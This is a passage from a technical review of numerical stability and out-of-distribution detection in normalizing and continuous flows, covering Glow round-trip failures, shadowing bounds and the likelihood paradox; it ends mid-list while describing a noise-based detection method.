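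None of these tasks involved density estimation, and the method may suit continuous flows poorly because it makes the initial field contract in every direction. With steps of 0.25, an eigenvalue of −4 is well inside the stability region of the midpoint method, but over a time of 1 it shrinks the data by a factor of 55. If the data already have a spread of about 1, training would have to undo this contraction. Finlay and colleagues instead set the last layer's weights to zero, so the flow starts as the identity map, which any solver can compute easily. With either initialization, training can move the weights away from their starting values. Westny and colleagues also caution that stability of the linear approximation does not guarantee stability of the full network, and the approximation is least informative far from the origin.

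### Fine-tuning on the finished output

Li and colleagues propose a short second phase after flow matching. They run the solver from a noise point x₀ to its numerical end point x̂(x₀), and then adjust the weights to reduce the distance to the paired data point x₁:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_1 - \hat{x}(x_0)\|^2$$

The paper calls this maximum likelihood estimation, but the loss is based on the assumption that outputs scatter around x₁ with Gaussian error, and it involves no Jacobian trace, unlike the likelihood that FFJORD maximises. If noise and data were paired at random and the model had no other information, the loss would be smallest when every noise point went to the average of the data. The toy experiment avoids this by pairing noise and data within each batch so that the distances between them are short.

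The fine-tuned robot controller succeeded in 81% of the simulated kitchen trials, compared with 74% for flow matching alone. Fine-tuning the model that had completed only a third of its training raised its success rate from 38% to 82%. On weather data, the average log-likelihood of held-out measurements rose from 17.98 to 18.31. However, some fine-tuned controllers got worse after peaking, which Li and colleagues attributed to overfitting. They also found images much harder than robot actions, because simulating a high-dimensional flow during training is difficult.

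The basic method acts on paths that start from ordinary noise, so it does not constrain the field where an OOD input starts its path in the scoring direction. Li and colleagues also offer an extension that adds a final stage to the flow, with a term modelled on viscosity that pulls nearby paths together wherever they are. With Gaussian noise on the inputs, the extension raised the kitchen success rate from 66% to 70%.

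Such a term could make scoring worse for a density model, because contraction during generation becomes expansion during scoring. Li and colleagues designed the term for models that only generate and did not test it in the scoring direction.

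## How often do flows fail numerically on unfamiliar inputs, and does the error always matter?

The clearest measurement of numerical failure on OOD inputs comes from layered flows. Behrmann and colleagues sent images from the data end of a flow F to the base distribution and back, and compared what returned with the original. Without numerical error, every input would return unchanged, so they measured the round-trip error

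$$\|x - F^{-1}(F(x))\|$$

When a trained Glow model encoded and then reconstructed several kinds of out-of-distribution images, the reconstructions contained infinite pixel values. Computing the likelihood requires only the encoding step, so a failed reconstruction does not by itself show that the likelihood is wrong.

### How an inverse explodes

Glow and RealNVP consist mainly of coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves one part of the input, x₁, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, x₂. An additive layer computes x₂ + t(x₁), and an affine layer computes g(x₁)·x₂ + t(x₁), where neural networks compute t and g. Inverting an affine layer requires subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by g(x₁), which magnifies any rounding error when g(x₁) is small. Behrmann and colleagues call an inverse "exploding" when it can stretch distances by arbitrarily large factors.

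One example uses x₁ = x₂ = 1, t = 0.123456789 and g = 0.1 in every layer. Each affine layer brings x₂ ten times closer to 0.137. After eight layers the remaining distance is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, close to the rounding error of a single-precision number near 0.137. Inverting the layers multiplies the rounding error by 10 eight times, so the recovered x₂ can be off by about 0.7. With eight additive layers the rounding errors only add up, to about a millionth at most.

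An additive layer has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(t) in both directions, where Lip(t) is the Lipschitz constant of t. An affine layer has no global bound because its derivative with respect to x₁ contains the product x₂·g′(x₁). It can be bounded only within a chosen range of inputs, and the bound gets weaker as the range widens. Keeping g between 0.5 and 1 ensures that the division at most doubles an error in x₂, but it doesn't remove the product, so there is still no global bound.

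Behrmann and colleagues trained image classifiers made of affine layers on CIFAR-10 with and without the likelihood loss, which discourages very small stretch factors at the training inputs. Without it, the smallest stretch factor was 1.9 × 10⁻¹² and the round-trip error was infinite. Adding it with a weight of 10⁻⁵ raised the smallest factor to about 0.04 and reduced the error to 0.0013, with no loss of accuracy.

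### Round trips outside the training data

The first out-of-distribution test used two-dimensional points on a checkerboard, with both coordinates between −4 and 4. Behrmann and colleagues trained two affine models, one with scale factors between 0 and 1 and the other with scale factors between 0.5 and 1, and a Residual Flow. Each layer of a Residual Flow computes y = x + g(x), where g is a network with a Lipschitz constant below 1. The layer is inverted by repeating x ← y − g(x), which converges because g shrinks distances.

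The first affine model became unstable outside the square and returned NaN densities there, so the likelihood itself also failed. The restricted model was more stable and gave no NaN values, but it still had exploding inverses outside the square, and its density had steep slopes. The Residual Flow had low errors everywhere. The models were deliberately large, to make failures visible in two dimensions.

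The second test ran published Glow and Residual Flow models, trained on CIFAR-10, on 10,000 images from each OOD dataset. These datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Places (scenes), tinyImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of object), and Rademacher noise, in which every value is one of two extremes.

| Images | Glow, infinite error | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, infinite error | Residual Flow, mean error |
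|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0072 |
| Rademacher noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0019 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Texture | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |

Besides failing on noise, Glow failed on more than a third of the tinyImageNet photographs, and its finite reconstructions of the rest had a mean error about 2,500 times as large as CIFAR-10's. But it reconstructed SVHN slightly better than its own training distribution. Such models are known for assigning high likelihoods to SVHN, so numerical failure cannot explain those likelihoods.

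The Residual Flow never failed outright, but on CIFAR-10 its error was about 460 times Glow's. It computes its inverse by iterating for a limited number of rounds, which probably explains much of the error. In a separate test on photographs of faces, Behrmann and colleagues found that errors visible after five rounds disappeared once the iteration converged.

In that separate test, Behrmann and colleagues also found failures very close to the training data. They changed a training image only within the range of the small random noise that evaluators add to pixel values, and searched for the version with the largest round-trip error. Both affine models, including the one with g restricted to between 0.5 and 1, returned NaN for images that looked identical to the originals. An affine flow can therefore fail on inputs that wouldn't ordinarily count as OOD, though finding them took a deliberate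 search.

### What does a failed round trip mean for the likelihood?

Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful where the model is numerically non-invertible, because the change-of-variables formula requires a one-to-one map. When the eight-layer example is extended to twenty layers, the computer sends a wide range of starting values to the same number, 0.1371742, so the computed map is not one-to-one and the formula does not apply.

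The formula can still give an accurate likelihood for the exact map that the computer approximates. In the twenty-layer example, x₂ contributes −0.93 from the Gaussian base density and 20·ln 0.1 = −46.05 from the determinant, for a total of −46.98. The rounding error in z barely affects this sum, even though x₂ cannot be recovered. The same is true of the cubic field discussed earlier. For the CIFAR-10 models, Behrmann and colleagues report reconstructions rather than scores, so the 38.9% figure does not show how many tinyImageNet likelihoods were wrong. The score was probably lost if the infinity arose while mapping x to z, but may have been fine if it arose only while mapping z back to x.

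A small round-trip error does not prove that the score is accurate. Suppose scoring stretches distances by a factor of 10,000, and the solver makes an error of 0.0001 near the start. The end point might then be 4 instead of 3, which lowers the log-density by 3.5. An accurate return trip shrinks the error back to 0.0001, so the reconstruction looks nearly perfect. Round-trip error mainly reveals directions in which scoring contracts and generation expands, but end-point errors grow most where scoring expands.

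### How do the bounds for neural ODEs compare?

Behrmann and colleagues list limits on how far common building blocks can stretch distances:

| Building block | Data to base | Base to data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling layer | 1 + Lip(t) | 1 + Lip(t) |
| Affine coupling layer | no global limit | no global limit |
| Residual layer | 1 + Lip(g) | 1/(1 − Lip(g)) |
| Neural ODE over a time T | e^(LT) | e^(LT) |

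If its vector field has a finite Lipschitz constant L, a neural ODE can stretch distances only by a limited factor, even on OOD inputs, as is true of additive and residual layers. It is most similar to the residual layer, because x + g(x) has the form of an Euler step. Twenty residual layers with Lip(g) = 0.5, which corresponds to L = 10 over a time of 1, can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 in the forward direction and 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 in the inverse direction. With more layers and proportionally smaller Lip(g), both limits approach e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, the limit for the neural ODE.

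The good results of the Residual Flow do not automatically carry over to continuous flows, because the Residual Flow enforces Lip(g) < 1 in every layer, while an ordinary continuous flow has no enforced cap on L. Even a finite cap can be too loose to explain a low measured error. A hundred residual layers with Lip(g) = 0.8 could in principle magnify errors 10⁷⁰-fold during inversion, so a low error must also reflect how the trained network behaves.

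Glow's failure rates carry over even less to continuous flows, because those rates depend on affine layers that divide by learned numbers, and continuous flows have no such division. A round trip through a continuous flow can still fail where scoring pulls nearby inputs much closer together, because generation then magnifies the errors.

### Conditional flows with unfamiliar conditions

A conditional flow generates an output from random noise and an input called the condition. In super-resolution, for example, the condition is a low-resolution image and the output is a sharp version of it. Hong, Park and Chun (2023) investigated why these models occasionally produce black regions or patches of random colour in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*.

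Hong and colleagues traced the artefacts to affine layers whose scale factor depends on the condition. Recent models cap this factor at 1. In a simplified one-layer model, they show that the likelihood loss pushes the factor up to 1 on familiar conditions, so dividing by it during generation is harmless. An unfamiliar condition can produce a factor far below 1. In a two-dimensional experiment with four affine layers, shifting the condition increased the variance more than 10,000-fold in one layer, while familiar conditions caused no such jump.

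For full-size models, they counted the conditions that gave at least one infinite pixel in ten generated images:

| Task and test data | Affine layers | Affine, factor at least 0.1 | Spline layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution, same source as training | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Super-resolution, OOD | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightening dark photographs, same source | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Brightening dark photographs, other dataset | 22% | 13% | 0% |

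The super-resolution model failed fifteen times as often on OOD conditions, but the brightening model failed about equally often on both datasets. To explain failures on same-source data, Hong and colleagues examined the encoder, the network that processes the condition. They measured how far an image's encoded features lie from those of the training images, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training features. In the super-resolution tests, broken pixels were more likely at larger distances. A condition that looks ordinary to a person can therefore have encoded features that are outliers relative to the training data.

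Keeping the scale factor above 0.1 removed the infinite pixels in super-resolution, but visible artefacts remained, so counting infinite pixels understates the problem. Hong and colleagues adapted spline layers from earlier work. These layers transform the input nonlinearly inside a fixed interval and only shift it outside that interval, so they cannot magnify very large values. They removed the artefacts, but training took roughly twice as long.

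All these failures occurred during generation. During scoring, the same layer multiplies by the small factor instead of dividing by it, so that step does not magnify errors. The explanation that training controls the stretching only for familiar conditions also applies to continuous flows, but the failure rates apply only to the affine layers.

### When a wrong path gives the right density

Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, found variational flows whose numerical paths were badly wrong but whose results were still usable. Variational flows approximate a distribution whose formula is known, instead of learning one from data. The paper's main example, MixFlow, applies the same map hundreds or thousands of times and averages the densities along the way. Xu and Campbell measured the numerical error by comparing ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with 2,048-bit arithmetic, which is practically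 exact.

The error in the paths grew exponentially, and in two synthetic examples it reached the scale of the target distribution in fewer than 100 applications of the map. Yet averages computed from the samples were off by about 1%, and log-densities by between 0.1% and 1%. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the use. At three bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −6,400 nats, so a 1% error would be 64 nats, enough to change the ranking of two similar images.

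Xu and Campbell explain the result with shadowing, an idea from the theory of dynamical systems. Suppose each of thirty steps doubles z, and the computer makes a single error of 10⁻⁸ in the first step. The other 29 doublings increase this error to 5.4. But an exact path that starts 5 × 10⁻⁹ away from x matches the computed path after every step, so the computed end point, though wrong for x, is exactly right for a nearly identical input.

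More generally, let δ be the largest error the computer makes in one step. A flow has the shadowing property if, for every numerical path, some exact path stays within a small distance ε of it at every step. Xu and Campbell prove that the computed log-density, log p̂(x), then satisfies

$$|\log \hat p(x) - \log p(x)| \le \varepsilon \left( G_p(x) + G_{\text{base}}(\hat z_N) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} G_{J_n}(\hat z_n) \right)$$

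Here ẑ₁ to ẑ_N are the computed points, and J_n is the factor by which layer n changes volume. For any function h, G_h(y) is the steepest slope of log h within a distance ε of y. The first term accounts for the small shift in the starting point, and the others account for the small distance between the numerical path and its exact shadow. Unlike the Lipschitz argument, this bound does not multiply the error from layer to layer.

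The bound helps only if the model's log-density is smooth around x, which it isn't in the doubling example. With a standard Gaussian base, the model's density has a standard deviation of 2⁻³⁰, so the shift of 5 × 10⁻⁹ changes the log-density at its centre by 14, and the score is wrong even though shadowing is perfect. A flow can avoid this if it stretches some directions while contracting others, so that paths separate quickly but the density stays smooth.

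### Can shadowing protect a single OOD score?

The bound applies to each input separately, and so does the test for shadowing. Xu and Campbell build a large matrix from the Jacobians along one numerical path and let λ be one divided by its smallest singular value. They also need M, a bound on the second derivatives of the layers near that path. If

$$2M\lambda^2\delta \le 1$$

then an exact path shadows the numerical one within ε = 2λδ. In principle, a user could run this test on a single OOD input.

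Xu and Campbell's experiments cover only ordinary inputs. They evaluated densities inside the target region or at samples from the target distribution, and estimated δ for MixFlow from draws of the reference distribution. An OOD input weakens several of the assumptions. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so one small δ may not hold along a path that goes far from the origin. In single precision, rounding a value near one million can cause an error of 0.03. The log-density may also be much steeper around an unfamiliar input, which makes the first term of the bound large. If the path has overflowed to infinity, as some of Glow's did, no exact finite path can shadow it.

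One of Xu and Campbell's examples shows that individual scores can fail even on familiar inputs. They tested a Hamiltonian flow, whose layers simulate a particle moving through the target distribution, at 100 points drawn from that distribution. On one target, the error in the log-density exceeded 1,000, but the evidence lower bound, an average that measures the overall quality of the approximation, was almost identical to its exact value. The shadowing distance was small, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ with 400 layers, but the learned log-density fluctuated so sharply that even a tiny shift in the input changed it enormously. The lower bound depends instead on the slope of the target's log-density, which stayed moderate. A detector needs the individual scores, so an accurate average does not make it reliable.

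Xu and Campbell leave continuous flows to future work, but judging by their numbers, the test would probably be much harder to pass there. For MixFlow, δ was about 10⁻¹⁴ and ε stayed below 10⁻¹⁰, so λ was at most 5,000. At λ = 5,000, the condition allows M to be as large as two million. With the same λ, a solver with errors of 10⁻⁵ per step would need M below 0.002, so each step would have to be almost linear, and ε would be 0.1. Tighter tolerances and shorter steps would help. The theorem also assumes that the volume change of each layer is known exactly at the computed points, while a continuous flow approximates it by integrating the trace. The matrix is another obstacle, because Xu and Campbell needed several minutes for problems with 9 and 21 dimensions, and its size grows with the square of the dimension.

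### What has been measured on continuous flows

A continuous flow normally has some round-trip error, even on familiar inputs. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020) analyse this error in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*. When a solver runs forwards and then backwards from the end point, each direction has its own discretization error. The two errors generally do not cancel, so the path misses its starting point. Coupling layers have an exact formula for the inverse, so their round-trip error comes only from rounding.

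In *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large image generator trained by flow matching, to turn images into noise and back. They found that the more generation magnified small changes in the noise, the larger the round-trip error was. They saw the same relationship in a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

They argue that inputs in low-density regions are especially at risk. By the change-of-variables formula, generation stretches distances around such an input by an average factor of

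$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(z)}{p(x)}\right)^{1/D}$$

where the average is the geometric mean over all D directions. In two dimensions, a density at x that is 10,000 times lower than at z means an average stretch of 100. In 3,072 dimensions, the same ratio means an average stretch of only 1.003, although single directions can stretch far more. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of instability approaches one as the dimension grows, under assumptions about how thinly the model spreads its probability and how real images differ from generated ones.

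This supports the expectation that continuous flows reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, but the study used no OOD benchmark and reported no likelihoods. A flow can reconstruct a low-density input badly and still score it accurately, because scoring contracts distances where generation stretches them, provided the contraction does not make the equation too stiff for the solver. The Glow experiment measured failure rates on named OOD datasets, but no study has done the same for a continuous flow.

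How much a likelihood error matters also depends on how the likelihood is used. Rehman and colleagues work on molecular models that use each sample's likelihood to reweight it, so the likelihoods need to be accurate. They note that earlier continuous flows for this task were limited to 2.3 million parameters or fewer because adaptive solvers, which control the likelihood error, require so much computation.

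A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. In *MATCH*, Kruse, Schween and Rosenhahn (2026) use flow matching on features from a pretrained image network to find defects in manufactured objects photographed from several sides. They leave out the Jacobian trace and score each input by the base density at its end point. This score is not a likelihood, but they report that detection did not suffer. In the speech model of Cao and colleagues, however, the end points alone were barely better than chance at detecting mispronounced sounds, so leaving out the trace does not always work.

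## If the likelihood is computed accurately, does it detect unfamiliar inputs?

A perfect solver only ensures that the score is the density the model defines. That density can still be higher on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones, which is called the likelihood paradox. In the earlier AUROC example, the paradox affected two points near the centre of a Gaussian, but with image models it affects whole datasets.

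### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 (photographs) and scored test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned much higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), averaged 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits. In histograms, the whole unfamiliar dataset was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers do not explain the averages. The reverse experiment gave the correct ranking, with a Glow trained on SVHN assigning lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

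Glow reconstructs SVHN accurately, so numerical failure is not the cause of this ranking. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the same ranking in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it and needs neither an ODE solver nor an inverse. Glow produced the ranking throughout training, so early stopping would not have removed it, though early stopping did help Cook and colleagues' detector on classifier features.

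Nalisnick and colleagues then split Glow's log-likelihood into the base log-density and the log-determinant. SVHN had a slightly lower base density than CIFAR-10, but its log-determinant was enough higher to give it the higher total likelihood. SVHN still had the higher likelihood when they restricted Glow to layers with the same determinant for every input, so the determinant can't be the whole explanation.

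### Why the densest point is not a typical one

The log-density of a standard Gaussian in D dimensions is

$$\log p(z) = -\frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

and it is highest at the origin. The chance that a random draw lands at a distance r from the origin is a different quantity. It is proportional to the density at that distance times the surface area of a sphere of radius r, which gives

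$$r^{D-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The logarithm of this expression has the derivative (D − 1)/r − r, so the most likely distance is √(D − 1). For a small colour image, D is 3,072 and this distance is 55.4. Almost all draws lie within a few units of that distance, in a region called the typical set. Fewer than one in 100 trillion lies within 50 units of the origin.

The log-density is −2,823 at the origin and about −4,359 in the typical set, so the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher at the origin. A detector that flags low densities therefore does not flag the origin, although the model would practically never generate it.

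Whole datasets can fall inside the typical set's shell in the same way. Suppose one dataset has independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, and another has the same mean but standard deviation 0.5. If each model fits its own dataset perfectly, the average scores in bits per dimension are:

| Model fitted to | Data with standard deviation 1 | Data with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
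| Standard deviation 1 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 3.21 | 1.05 |

The first model assigns higher likelihood to the narrower dataset than to its own, while the second model ranks the two correctly. This example reproduces the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN without estimation error or a solver. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the behaviour of their constant-determinant flows similarly, using the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

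### Continuous flows rank images the same way

Josias and Brink, in *Multimodal base distributions in conditional flow matching generative models* (2024), trained continuous flows by flow matching on four datasets. They scored each model on its own test set and on one other dataset, using a standard Gaussian base and an alternative described below. The scores are in bits per dimension:

| Trained on | Scored on | Standard base | Mixture base |
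|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.32 | 2.41 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 3.83 | 3.94 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.87 | 3.39 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.75 | 2.29 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 4.68 | 5.13 |

The models trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST assign higher likelihood to the unfamiliar dataset, while those trained on SVHN and MNIST rank the datasets correctly. With the standard base, the scores varied by 0.02 or less between training runs. The CIFAR-10 model's gap of 1.10 bits per dimension corresponds to a density ratio of about 10¹⁰¹⁷.

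The paradox occurs with or without maximum likelihood training. Flow matching models show it, although they fit velocities and never maximise the likelihood. Voleti, Oberman and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows*, trained continuous flows by maximum likelihood, building each image up from coarse to fine resolution, and found the same OOD behaviour as in other likelihood-based models. They also used the kinetic and Jacobian penalties of Finlay and colleagues, which make the equation easier to solve but did not correct the ranking.

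Even with a careful solver, the likelihood can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and solved its equation with dopri5. The log-likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.105, far worse than chance.

In Josias and Brink's CIFAR-10 model, SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 on both parts of the likelihood, whereas in Glow it had the lower base density. The difference in base log-density was small, since both datasets fell roughly between −4,400 and −4,250, around the typical value calculated above, and their histograms overlapped heavily. The total log-likelihood gap was about 2,340, so nearly all of it must come from the accumulated Jacobian trace.

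This overlap led Josias and Brink to try a different base distribution. In a two-dimensional example, an OOD point between two clusters of data flowed to the centre of the standard Gaussian, where the density is high. They replaced the Gaussian with a mixture that has one component per class, centred at the average training image of that class. The point then landed between the components, at low density. On images, the change made every score in the table worse and left the order unchanged. It also caused the CIFAR-10 model to generate a narrower range of images. Recall, the share of real images that resemble some generated one, fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

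Josias and Brink's earlier paper, *Multimodal base distributions for continuous-time normalising flows* (2023), had more encouraging results. They trained flows by maximum likelihood on two of six crescents of points in a plane. With a mixture base, the score in bits per dimension rose with the distance between the tested crescent and the training crescents, as a detector's score should. With a single Gaussian base, the paradox still appeared for one of the two choices of training crescents. The mixture's advantage disappeared on 16×16 versions of FashionMNIST, where the clothing scored 3.86 and the MNIST digits 3.22.

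In two dimensions, the most likely distance from the centre of a standard Gaussian is only 1, so the density at a typical draw is not much lower than at the centre. The gap between density and typicality at D = 3,072 is almost absent here. A detector's success on two-dimensional data is therefore little evidence that it will work on images.

The 2023 paper also shows that an average likelihood can hide large differences between classes in the training data. One model was trained on 1,280 zeros and 1,280 ones from MNIST, and it assigned much lower likelihoods to the zeros than to the ones. The unfamiliar digits, 2 to 9, received likelihoods similar to those of the zeros, so no threshold could reject them and keep the zeros.

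### Do the scores reflect pixels or objects?

The training objective does not determine which unfamiliar images get a high likelihood. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of out-of-distribution points, there is another density that has the same values on the training points and arbitrarily high values at the out-of-distribution points. Both densities have the same training loss, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

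Kirichenko and colleagues argue that flows are biased towards local pixel patterns. A coupling layer in RealNVP predicts some of the pixels from their neighbours, and the likelihood rises when those predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any kind of picture, so a layer trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. The flow has enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when it is trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second, but in that experiment faces from the CelebA dataset still scored about as high as CIFAR-10.

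Continuous flows have no coupling layers, so this mechanism does not carry over directly, but a test with shuffled images suggests that they share the bias. Josias and Brink cut each CIFAR-10 test image into 4 or 16 patches and shuffled them. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images through the features of a pretrained classifier, rose from about 0 to 33 with 4 patches and to 99 with 16. The likelihoods fell only marginally, and the histograms for shuffled and original images overlapped almost completely. Voleti and colleagues, who introduced the test, likewise found that images shuffled in large patches had likelihoods close to those of the originals.

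Shuffling an image's patches destroys the object but leaves most of the local structure in place. In a 32×32 image, only about 3% of adjacent pixel pairs lie across a seam when there are 4 patches, and about 10% when there are 16. A score based on neighbouring pixels should therefore hardly change, which matches the result.

A related explanation is image complexity, usually measured by how far a lossless compressor can shrink the file. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels and more complex by adding noise. All five layered flows they tested mapped simpler images to points of higher base density. In the three whose determinant varies with the input, simpler images also had larger determinants, so both parts of the likelihood were higher.

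Bomatter and colleagues found matching evidence in a continuous flow. On corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for four kinds of added noise but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Reversing the detector to flag high likelihoods would catch blurred images and house numbers but miss every noisy image. Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, also found that likelihood falls as complexity rises in a diffusion ODE.

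Image complexity only partly explains the likelihoods. Josias and Brink gave their FashionMNIST model an entirely white image, which compresses to almost nothing. With the standard base distribution, the image's likelihood matched the most common values on the FashionMNIST test set, although complexity alone would predict a far higher likelihood. How common the pixel values are in the training data also seems to matter.

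### How much of the score is entropy?

Part of the effect follows from an exact identity. If Q is the distribution of the test data and p is the model's density, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\log p(x)\right] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy H(Q) measures how spread out the test data are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model fits them, and it is zero for a perfect fit. Ideally, a detector would use only the KL term. When the OOD data have much lower entropy than the training data, the divergence from a poor fit may not be large enough to offset the lower entropy.

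Nobody knows the true entropy of SVHN, but a model trained on SVHN gives a rough estimate, because its own misfit should be small. Josias and Brink's scores with the standard base can then be divided as follows, in bits per dimension:

| Test data | Model trained on | Score | Estimated entropy | Estimated misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 2.32 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.83 | 3.42 | 0.41 |
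| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 4.68 | 2.87 | 1.81 |

The CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers worse than a specialised model does, by 0.21 bits per dimension, or about 450 nats per image. But the estimated entropy of the house numbers is 1.31 bits per dimension lower than that of the photographs, so the CIFAR-10 model still assigns them higher likelihoods. When a model trained on house numbers is tested on the photographs, the entropy difference and the misfit both lower the photographs' likelihood, so the model correctly ranks them below house numbers. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a model of the OOD data would reveal the misfit, but a detector's designer rarely has such a model.

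The complexity explanation accounts only for the entropy term in the identity, because compressed size estimates the information in a single image. It does not explain why the misfit is so small, but the bias towards local pixel patterns may explain that.

### Does a typicality test solve the problem?

If familiar inputs map to a shell of radius 55.4, a detector could flag any end point too far from it. This test would flag an end point at the origin, but it could miss real OOD images because they may land on the shell too. Osada and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 and SVHN images both concentrated around that radius, and the test separated them with an AUROC of only 0.479.

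The result depends on the flow. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.934 for that pair from the same radius test on a Residual Flow. But with MNIST as training data and FashionMNIST as OOD data, the test scored 0.006, because almost every clothing image landed closer to the expected radius than the digits did. The plain likelihood scored 0.979 on the same data.

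Another version of the test flags inputs whose total log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. For the continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues report that this version raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. On CelebA the AUROC reached only 0.421, because the faces' likelihoods fall in the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range. The test most strongly flagged simple CIFAR-10 images with constant backgrounds.

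Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the fitted model. The Gaussian example shows that even a perfect model can rank inputs wrongly, so model error is not necessary for failure. Image models do contain such errors, though, and the measured scores are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

### Correcting for complexity

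An older fix subtracts an image's compressed size from its score, both in bits per dimension. Bomatter and colleagues tried it on continuous flows, with PNG as the compressor. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.105 to 0.782. With CelebA as training data, it fell from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN and from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10. In the last case, the fixed subtraction turned a usable detector into one that usually ranks CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than CelebA images.

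Osada and colleagues treat complexity as a separate variable instead. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the compressed sizes and base log-densities of the training images, and flag test images with an unusual pair of values. With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.919 and 1.00 on twelve OOD datasets, including faces, rooms and artificial noise. When the method was trained on SVHN, the AUROC fell below 0.60 on photographs of towers. All of these results come from layered flows. The method also needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for data other than images.

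### Training the flow on features

If the flow fails because it is trained on pixels, training it on features that describe the image's content could help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features that EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, extracted from each image. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the AUROC rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on features for SVHN, and from 0.56 to almost 1 for CelebA. It was also near 1 for the other pairs of these three datasets. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

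They also tested two tabular physics datasets, with 15 and 50 variables. They trained RealNVP on one class of events and used the other as OOD data. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so the training class usually received higher likelihoods, but the two classes overlapped considerably.

For continuous flows, the evidence comes from Josias's thesis, *Reliable likelihoods for out-of-distribution data from continuous-time normalising flows*. Josias trains flow-matching models on features from a pretrained classifier, a pretrained autoencoder and an autoencoder trained from scratch. Likelihoods on out-of-distribution data can be reliable when the features keep no image-specific structure. The generated samples are worse, but this hardly matters for detection.

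Detection in this approach depends heavily on the feature extractor. If the extractor maps an unfamiliar input to ordinary features, the flow cannot distinguish that input from familiar ones, however accurately the likelihood is computed. Numerical problems also remain possible, because unfamiliar features can lie outside the region where training shaped the vector field.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

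Kim and Yoon start from the entropy term. In a first experiment, they added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images and scored them with Glow. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. In practice, the images that should receive noise are not known in advance, so the full method uses a measure of similarity to choose them.

1. A pretrained classifier computes features for the test image and for every training image.
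2. The method finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image's features and any training image's.
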